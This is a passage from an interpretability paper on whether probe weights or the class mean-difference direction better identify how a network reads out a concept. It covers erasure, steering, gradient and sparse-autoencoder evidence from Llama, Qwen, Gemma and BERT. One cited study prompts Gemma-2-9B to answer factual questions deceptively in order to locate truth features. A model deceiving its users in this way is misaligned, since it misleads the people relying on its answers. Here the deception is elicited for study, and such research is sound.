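In the GPT-2 and Llama 2 experiments, the covariance direction or something close to it affected behaviour more than the probe weights did. It is tempting to conclude that the network represents the concept along a. To test this inference, suppose a later layer uses the representation only through a weighted sum u·x. Call u the readout vector. (Real networks compute many such sums, but one is enough for the argument.)

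The average score differs between the two classes by

u·(μ₁ − μ₀) = u·a/(p(1 − p)).

An edit with matrix P replaces a by Pa in this formula. Mean projection and LEACE both make Pa zero, so they close the gap for every possible u. Removing the probe weights instead gives

u·Pa = u·a − (u·w)(w·a)/(w·w),

which does depend on u. The tilted clouds from the brain-imaging literature, with class means at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) and probe weights proportional to (1, 2), show how much:

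| Readout vector u | Gap before any edit | Gap after removing w | Gap after removing a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), parallel to a | 3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| (1, 2), parallel to w | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −1), perpendicular to w | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| (0, 1), perpendicular to a | 0 | −1.2 | 0 |

The last column is zero in every row, so we can't tell from the closed gap which readout vector the network uses. We would expect a large behavioural effect after removing a whether the network uses a, w or almost any other vector. The effect rules out only a readout vector perpendicular to a.

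Removing w is more informative. If GPT-2 had picked up gender mainly through the probe weights, removing them should have changed its pronouns, but the pronouns hardly changed. This is evidence against w as the readout vector, but it isn't evidence for a, because many other vectors are also far from w. The last row also shows that removing w can create a gap in a score that previously did not depend on the concept.

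The covariance direction might also seem more important because removing it makes a larger edit. Representations often vary a lot along the direction that mean projection removes, whereas probe weights tend to lie along directions with little variance. In the tilted clouds, the edit size is 3.27 for removing a and 0.53 for removing w. Removing a would therefore affect a network more even if the network were equally sensitive to all directions.

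The usual random control doesn't correct for this, because it matches the number of directions but not their variance. Jiang therefore also removed random directions with nearly the same variance as the probe's direction, and the models lost at most 0.4% of their above-chance accuracy. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a similar control when it erased three concepts from BERT with LEACE and checked whether each erasure affected the right tasks. Eight of 11 checks passed. In one that failed, erasing negation should have made BERT worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy fell from 59% to 45.7% at layer 6, but the erasure slightly raised average accuracy across the deeper layers.

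Even a well-controlled effect may involve a concept other than the one being erased. In the earlier example, where the task and concept labels have a correlation of 0.8, the covariance direction is (0.8, 1). Suppose the network uses only the task coordinate, so u is (1, 0). Mean projection removes 87% of the variance of the network's score, and performance suffers even though the network never used the concept coordinate.

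### Experiments that could identify the readout vector

Adding vectors to a representation can reveal more than removing them. Adding v changes the score by u·v, so comparing the changes produced by different vectors gives information about u.

Adding the mean difference alone doesn't help much, because for any u it shifts the score by u·(μ₁ − μ₀), the normal gap between the classes. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) did this with a direction separating "Yes" from "No" verdicts. Adding one unit raised the logit for "correct", relative to "incorrect", by 2.39. Directions fitted to shuffled labels raised it by about 0.002, and random directions by even less. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used a partial-least-squares direction, which for a single component is the covariance direction. Steering with it changed a model's answers by 9.1 percentage points,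 compared with −0.8 for a random direction. Both results show that u·a isn't zero, but not that u is parallel to a.

A negative result for the probe weights also doesn't rule out an effect from the mean difference. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained a logistic probe to detect when a language model would carry an error forward in its written reasoning. Adding or subtracting the probe's weights changed the error rate no more than random directions did. This suggests that u is nearly perpendicular to w, but using the mean difference instead might still have changed the error rate.

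A sharper test would use the part of w that is perpendicular to a, and the part of a that is perpendicular to w. In the tilted clouds, these point along (0, 1) and (2, −1). Adding (0, 1) raises a score with weights (1, 2) by 2 and leaves one with weights (1, 0) unchanged. Adding (2, −1) leaves the first score unchanged and raises the second by 2. The test works only if a and w point in different directions, which they don't always do. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found average cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 between logistic weights and mean differences for compassion in two models, but only 0.80 for honesty in one of them.

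Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, came closest to this kind of test. They steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B along the weights of a ridge probe, which move from approximate probe weights to the mean difference as the penalty λ increases. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally, which makes the comparison fair in that respect.

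The best probes had a penalty λ close to τ, the average variance within the classes. For truthfulness, steering with the probe direction at λ = τ had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better. Much of that advantage disappeared when the probe and the steering used the same texts. In 59 of 60 cases across ten layers, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the mean difference as the best direction for probing.

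Sadeghi and Becker also predicted how strong each effect would be if only the component along the mean difference mattered. This amounts to assuming that u is parallel to a. Each cell gives the predicted effect and then the measured one, as a share of the effect of the mean difference:

| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.38, 0.21 | 0.74, 0.74 | 0.96, 1.00 |
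| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.33, 0.25 | 0.79, 0.80 | 1.11, 1.12 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.33, 0.64 | 0.53, 1.07 | 0.58, 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.59, 0.76 | 0.93, 1.21 | 1.12, 1.29 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.63, 0.79 | 1.03, 1.42 | 1.19, 1.51 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.57, 1.00 | 0.83, 1.27 | 0.86, 1.16 |

For truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, the prediction is very accurate except near the probe end. In Gemma, the measured effects are up to twice as large as predicted, so components perpendicular to the mean difference must also influence the output. With matched texts, Gemma's truthfulness direction at λ = τ steered 30% better than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had become much weaker. The covariance direction therefore approximates the readout vector well in some cases and poorly in others. Even where the prediction is accurate, 14 directions can't determine a vector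 with thousands of components.

Gradients can measure all the components at once. If a later layer computes u·x, the derivative of its output with respect to x is u. In a real network the derivative changes from input to input, but one can average it over inputs and compare the average with a and w.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did something similar with a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to write each of its representations as a sum of a few learned vectors, called features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe weights, and separately by how strongly each one affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

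Removing 54 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The contrast was weaker when the features were chosen on one half of the data and removed on the other: removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%. Choosing features by both their activity and their probe weights changed nearly three times as many answers as using the weights alone (17.6% against 6.1%). This resembles converting a filter to a pattern, which also takes into account how much the representation varies in each direction.

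A gradient describes only small changes, so it can miss a concept that matters only when the representation moves a long way. Removal is also limited, because it can put inputs into a state that neither class normally occupies. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) therefore distinguishes removing information from changing what the representation encodes, for example by switching a grammatical property from one value to the other. *LIBERTy* tests LEACE only on disease detection, where a label of 0 naturally means that a symptom is absent, and compares the estimated effects with those of counterfactual texts. Such texts can show whether a model responds to the concept itself or to something correlated with it, but neither u nor the effect of an erasure can show this alone.
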